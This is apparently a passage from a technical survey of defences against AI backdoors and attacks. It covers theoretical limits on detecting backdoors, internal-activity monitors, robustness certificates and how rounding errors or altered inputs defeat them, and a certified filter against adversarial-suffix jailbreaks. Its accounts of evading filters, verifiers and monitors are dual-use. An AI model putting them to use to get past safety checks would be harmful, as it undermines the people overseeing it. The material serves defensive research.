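Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule *f*, so that *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) for every *r*. To find *f*(*x*), the user picks a random *r*, asks the model about *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. In a suitable number system, each of these inputs is uniformly random on its own, so a trigger hidden in *x* has no special effect. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and repeating with new values of *r* reduces the error further.

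The defence is strong because it depends on a property of the correct answers, which the attacker does not control, but it applies only to tasks with that property. Whether a customer will repay a loan does not follow a linear rule, and nobody has found a comparable rule for recognising deception in a transcript.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues asked when a defender can notice that a particular input is a trigger, if the attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If the model's function belongs to a class that is easy to learn, the defender can relearn it from its outputs on random inputs and raise an alarm when the outputs of the two versions differ. Defence is sometimes possible even when learning is not. But it is impossible for function classes rich enough to support obfuscation, which means rewriting a program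 so that it still works but nobody can understand how. Large neural networks can compute very complicated functions, so the positive result may not cover them.

How the backdoor gets into the model also matters. Many known attacks on language models work by poisoning, in which the attacker adds training examples that pair triggers with bad behaviour. Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proved that an attacker who relies only on the labels of such examples can't get cryptographic protection. The attack works only if the training procedure can learn the trigger rule from the examples, and in that case a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

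Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacked models applied it correctly to 86–94% of new inputs, and the defender's reconstructions were right on 85–93%. When the rule was designed to be hard to learn, neither the models nor the reconstructions did better than guessing.

The defender needs representative examples of triggers, and getting them may be the hardest part. In another test, Kaneko generated examples with an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked for triggers that combined up to eight phrases, although longer combinations needed more examples, and it usually failed with ten phrases.

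The table compares the results on detecting backdoors and their triggers.

| How the backdoor gets in | What the defender has | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker adds a signature check to a finished model | Answers to chosen inputs | Defender cannot detect the backdoor | One-way functions exist |
| Attacker rigs the random numbers used in training | Weights and training data | Defender cannot detect the backdoor in two simple types of network | Lattice problems or planted clique are hard |
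| Attacker chooses the model's function directly | The full model and a suspect input | Defender can recognise triggers for easily learned functions, but not for general programs | Secure obfuscation exists, for the negative part |
| Attacker poisons training labels | The full model and labelled examples of triggers | Defender can reconstruct any trigger rule that the attack installs | The examples are representative |

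### Filters and monitors in use

Many AI companies also put a filter between the model and its users to block harmful prompts or answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it can be computationally infeasible for a filter separate from the model to recognise some harmful prompts and answers. This result doesn't rule out certified filters that cover only a stated set of changes to a prompt.

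A monitor can avoid some of the limits on outside filters by examining the model's internal activity. Anthropic considers this increasingly urgent because written reasoning may reveal less as models learn to do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

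Anthropic already uses monitors in production that are based on a model's internal activity. According to Lindsey, improving, evaluating and deploying such monitors has become more urgent. Calibration could limit their false alarms, but Anthropic would have to repeat it for each new model, because scores may not be comparable between models. Limiting their misses would require a representative collection of real misbehaviour. Until Anthropic has one, it can measure how often the monitors catch the incidents it already knows about, but not how many others they miss.

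## Tests of robustness certificates

Calibration limits a detector's errors on ordinary inputs, but not on inputs altered to evade it. A robustness certificate covers some of those alterations. It is a computed guarantee that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a particular input. If a filter labels an image harmful with a certified radius of 0.5, no change smaller than 0.5 can make it label the image harmless. The guarantee needs no hardness assumption, so it holds however much computing power the attacker has.

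A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If a filter labels a harmful image as harmless, that label can get a certificate too.

### Randomized smoothing

Large neural networks are hard to certify directly, because working out how a small change spreads through many layers takes too much computation. Randomized smoothing avoids this by ignoring how the network works inside. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for a version that replaces the network's answer with a vote among noisy copies of the image. Each copy has random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ added to every colour value. To certify an image, the software does the following:

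1. It classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most common answer as the candidate.
2. It classifies 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how many get the candidate answer.
3. From this count it calculates *p*, a lower bound on the candidate's true share of the vote. The method sets *p* too high at most once in 1,000 times.
4. If *p* is above one half, it returns the candidate answer with a certified radius. Otherwise it declines to answer.

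The radius is

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal distribution has a share *p* of its values below. For *p* = 99% this is 2.33, so with noise of 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

When an attacker moves the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies may cross into a region where the network gives another answer. Nobody knows where that region is, so the proof assumes the worst case, in which a flat boundary lies directly in the image's path and cuts off the losing 1% of copies. This boundary is 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the centre of the cloud. If the image moves exactly that far, the boundary passes through the centre and the vote is tied. After any shorter move, the candidate still has a majority.

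Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.16 is too small to cover some changes that nobody would notice. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and raising each by one step out of 255 changes the image by a distance of √150,528 / 255, or 1.52.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2019 no other certified method had worked on ImageNet. Their classifier gave a correct and certified answer for 49% of the test images at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate even on unaltered images. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

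### Valid certificates for wrong answers

A year later, *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed how to alter images so that classifiers certified the wrong label. The changes were far larger than the certified radius but hard to notice, because they were smooth shifts in light and shade that barely affected the colours. In one example, a smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and certified that label with a large radius.

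The theorem still held, because each altered image lay well outside the certified distance from the original, and everything close to the altered image got the same wrong label. But a user who treated a large radius as a sign that an answer was trustworthy would have been misled. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the average radius at a noise level of 0.12 was 0.14 for natural images and 0.22 for altered ones. The radii of the altered images varied little, so a rule that accepted only answers with a radius of at least 0.20 would have let nearly all of them through and rejected most of the natural ones.

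The results on ImageNet were weaker. At a noise level of 0.25, the altered images had about the same average radius as natural ones. At 0.5, their average radius was 0.38, compared with 0.61 for natural images. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each image to save computation, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

They also attacked CROWN-IBP, which calculates limits on how far a small change to the input can shift each layer of the network. With certificates covering changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 in every colour value, these networks gave a correct, certified label to about 28% of natural images and a wrong, certified label to about 33% of the altered images.

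Certificates can also help attackers. An attacker who knows the certified radius doesn't need to search inside it. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information and finds the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks. A company that certifies its filter therefore has a reason to keep the radii private.

### Rounding errors

The proofs behind these certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched inside the certified radius for altered inputs that changed a classifier's answer, though none should exist there. The simplest models they tested were linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. The exact radius for such a classifier is the distance from the input to the boundary.

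Rounding also affects the computed size of a change, so for the linear classifiers the team counted successes twice, once using the size given by ordinary arithmetic and once using a strict upper limit on the true size.

| Target | Success, ordinary measurement | Success, strict measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | About 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers of handwritten digits | Up to 23.24% | Up to 0.16% |
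| Small neural network checked by β-CROWN | 2.6% | Not tested |
| Small neural network checked by an exact solver | 15.83% | Not tested |

Most of these violations would not help an attacker. In one case the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the change measured 333.6087764918924. An attacker who could make that change could just as easily make a slightly larger one, which the certificate does not cover.

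Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius would not reliably fix this, however, because the rounding error grows with the size of the values and the number of operations. In a linear model with extreme values, it reached about 1,000. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, in which the computer carries a lower and an upper limit through every step, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. The lower limit on the radius is then safe to report. With this fix, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

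They also reported success rates of up to 21.11% against randomized smoothing. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, could not reproduce this and suspected the result was due to luck. A smoothed classifier takes a majority vote over random noisy copies of the input, so an attacker who tries enough inputs will eventually get a wrong majority by chance. The original figures fit this explanation, since the success rate was 21.11% with 100 copies but 4.79% with 10,000 copies at the same noise level.

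But Voráček and Hein found a more serious problem with smoothing. The proof requires the noisy copies of two similar images to overlap, so that a vote around one image also provides information about how the network behaves around the other. In computer arithmetic, however, the last digits of a noisy copy retain traces of the original. They estimated that, for a typical small photograph, there is another image only two brightness steps away whose noisy copies have at most about a two in ten million chance of matching those of the first. A vote around the first image therefore provides almost no information about the second.

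They designed classifiers to exploit this. One received a certified radius of 1.26 around a point, although its answer changed at a distance of about 0.8. Another received a radius of 3 for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although a change of size 1 or less could flip each answer. Ordinary networks showed no such problem in their tests. A dishonest company could obtain false certificates on test images it knew in advance, much as some carmakers programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests.

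For images, the repair can add very little computing time. The software rounds every noisy colour value to a whole step before the network sees it. It draws these rounded values directly, using random whole numbers and exactly calculated probabilities, so rounding no longer leaves a trace. The only assumption is a source of fair coin tosses. On ImageNet, certification with 10,000 copies took 8.67 seconds per image instead of 8.65 when the software reused the same noise for all images, and 129 seconds when it generated new noise for each one. Certified accuracy hardly changed. In the first example above, the repaired method certified a radius of only 0.6, which is correct.

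### Verifiers for neural networks

Given enough time, a complete verifier is supposed to either prove that no input change within a stated distance alters the network's answer or produce a change that does. It does not rely on sampling. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) introduced a complete verifier called MIPVerify, which could handle a network with more than 100,000 units.

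Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, pointed out that this guarantee holds only if the network uses unlimited precision and the verifier is reliable. They used rounding errors to design networks that were less robust than the verifier calculated. The attacker here supplies the network, as in the backdoor theorems. A regulator who accepted outside companies' networks because of a verifier's report would be exposed to this attack.

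An attacker may be able to defeat a certificate without tampering with the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained networks to be robust in the usual way and changed only the brightness of test images. They found images that MIPVerify wrongly declared safe. The errors also depended on the software and hardware that ran the network, since different programs add the same numbers in different orders. Jia and Rinard tested five standard ways of running one network, and each needed its own counterexamples. A certificate is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the network will run.

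Some verifiers track limits on their own rounding, and so avoid the errors that Zombori and colleagues exploited. They can still approve a malicious network, because they analyse an ideal, full-precision version of it. The network's maker can design it to behave well in that version and switch its answers only on the customer's machine. The verifier's proof is then correct but applies to a different program from the one in use, much like the proofs for SSH. The remedy is to prove the property for the exact arithmetic of the deployed system, or to run networks that use only whole numbers, which avoid the problem.

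### A certified filter for prompts

Attackers can get a chatbot to answer a harmful request by adding a string of apparent nonsense to it. In one series of experiments, a computer search found such strings, and 20 tokens were enough to make GPT-3.5 comply with most harmful requests. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed erase-and-check, a filter with a guarantee against such attacks.

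The method needs a base filter that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. To guard against up to 20 tokens added at the end, the software runs the base filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. If the base filter flags any of these 21 versions, the software blocks the prompt.

If an attacker adds at most 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt, so the software blocks the altered prompt whenever the base filter would have caught the original. The proof holds however the attacker found the added text. The software is therefore certain to catch at least as large a share of harmful prompts altered this way as the base filter catches of unaltered ones.

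That rate came from experiments, and no theorem supports it. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% for a filter based on the language model Llama 2, using 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a small classifier, caught all 120 prompts they tested it on. That result gives 95% confidence only that the true rate on similar prompts is above 97.5%. The classifier had been trained on other prompts from the same collection, so it might do worse on harmful requests written by other people.

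The certificate still made a large difference. Without it, 12 well-chosen tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate from 100% to zero. With erase-and-check, no string of up to 20 tokens added to the end of those prompts could have evaded detection.

The cost depends on where the attacker can add text. For an altered prompt of 100 tokens, the number of versions to check grows as follows:

- Up to 20 tokens at the end: 21 versions.
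- One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere: about 1,800 versions.
- Up to six separate tokens scattered anywhere: about 1.3 billion versions.

The prompts in the experiments were short, which limited how many versions of each prompt had to be checked. Even so, checking for scattered adversarial tokens with DistilBERT took 0.32 seconds per prompt for up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. A faster variant checks a random 30% of the versions. In one test it caught more than 90% of the attacks and took less than 0.03 seconds, but it has no certificate because it may skip the version with all the adversarial tokens erased.

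Checking more versions also creates more chances for a false alarm. For example, "How do I build a bomb shelter?" is harmless, but without its last word it looks like a request for a bomb. When the software erased up to 20 tokens from the end, it labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Llama 2 became less accurate when the software had to check for blocks inserted anywhere in the prompt. DistilBERT stayed more accurate, probably because its training had included shortened versions of safe prompts.

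### Whether attackers stay inside the certified set

Erase-and-check's guarantee covers only added text, up to a length limit. If an attacker rewords the request, translates it, replaces a single word or surrounds the request with a fictional scenario longer than the limit, the original prompt is not among the versions the software checks. In these cases, nothing guarantees that the base filter will recognise the new prompt.

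Researchers who study images usually limit the size of a change because they assume the attacker wants it to go unnoticed. The altered images of 2020 showed that a large change can still be inconspicuous. The assumption makes little sense for prompts, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, because someone who sends a harmful request to a chatbot has no reason to hide the change from a human reader. The attacker only wants the filter to miss the request and the chatbot to answer it.

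A certificate is most useful when something outside the classifier restricts the attacker to the certified changes. If a program sends a chatbot a fixed text and lets a stranger add at most 20 tokens at the end, erase-and-check covers everything the stranger can do. On a chatbot where users can type anything, it blocks one easy, automated attack, and the attacker has to use another.

A company could use its own records to estimate how much protection the certificate gives. Suppose it has records of 1,000 attempts to evade its filter, and in 150 of them the attacker added at most 20 tokens to the end of an ordinary harmful request. If the base filter catches 92% of those 150 requests without the added text, the certificate would have guaranteed blocking 138 of the 1,000 attempts. That share would probably fall after the company introduced the certified filter, because attackers would switch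 to methods the certificate doesn't cover.
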